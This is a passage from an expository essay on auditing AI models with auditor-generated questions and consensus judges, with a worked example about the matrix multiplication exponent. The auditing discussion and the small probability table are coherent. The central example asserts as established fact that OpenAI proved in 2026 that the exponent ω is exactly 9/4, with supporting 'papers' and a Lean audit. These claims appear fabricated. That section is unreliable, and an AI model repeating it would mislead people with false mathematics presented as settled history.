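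That assumption seems reasonable for the small model they tested, PaliGemma2-3B. They had the auditor write 20,000 questions and got reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and people rechecked disagreements. The target was wrong on 91.1% of the questions, so it can have been right while the other models disagreed with it on at most 8.9%. Without its special training, the auditor found errors with only 21.4% of its questions.

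The result would probably be different for a model stronger than its judges. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, the target is right with probability t, the consensus is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the target is right is

t(1 − q) / [t(1 − q) + q(1 − t)].

| Target's accuracy | Consensus accuracy | Target right when they disagree |
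| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 95% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 83% |

Real models share some errors, and these never appear as disagreements. The more accurate side is therefore right in an even larger share of the disagreements.

An auditor also can't assume that the model that is stronger overall is stronger on every subject. Liu and colleagues found that the 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 was worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting, recognising colours and avoiding hallucinations on the difficult images they examined. The auditor needs each model's accuracy on the kind of question in dispute and, without labels, has to estimate it from similar questions that people can check.

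The choice of judge matters more once developers retrain a model on the audit's results. Adding AuditDM's questions to the training data raised PaliGemma2-3B's score on questions about diagrams from 76.0 to 85.3, which is good evidence that many of the errors were real. But on a task that required locating objects precisely, performance fell as the researchers added more generated questions, which they attribute to the difficulty of producing accurate answers for them. Retraining a strong model on the consensus of weaker ones could similarly remove something the strong model had right.

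### An exponent of 9/4

Until 2026, an auditor who trusted expert opinion would have had the wrong reference answer to a famous question in computer science, which is how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach, and it can't be below 2 because the product has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2.

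They had no proof of this. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on the matter came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out a concrete method. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. It shows that a faster method could be used to test whether the items in a list are all different in fewer steps than a separate theorem allows. So ω, the smallest possible exponent, is exactly 9/4. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is ten times n².

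If an auditor had asked several models for ω in 2025, most would probably have repeated the experts' expectation, and a model that answered 9/4 would have looked wrong against both the human reference and the models' consensus. Without a proof, it could not have justified its answer. Surprising answers are not generally right, even from a system that has produced important discoveries. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts from the same collection in October after finding a sign error. None of the three had a computer-checked proof.

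The result about ω has a formal proof in the language Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate checking programs accepted a rebuild of a central part of the lower bound. Nobody has to trust the model that found the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. For example, the Lean version doesn't allow division, while the theorem in OpenAI's paper does. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that methods over infinite fields can avoid division without changing it.

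Most relations in an audit can't be checked this way. No proof could establish whether a classifier should group sharks with dolphins, and data from more patients can support a model's link between a symptom and a disease but not prove it. But an auditor can record how well supported each relation in the human reference is. "ω = 2" was a conjecture, and the rule about queens is advice with known exceptions, so a conflict with either is only a reason to investigate.
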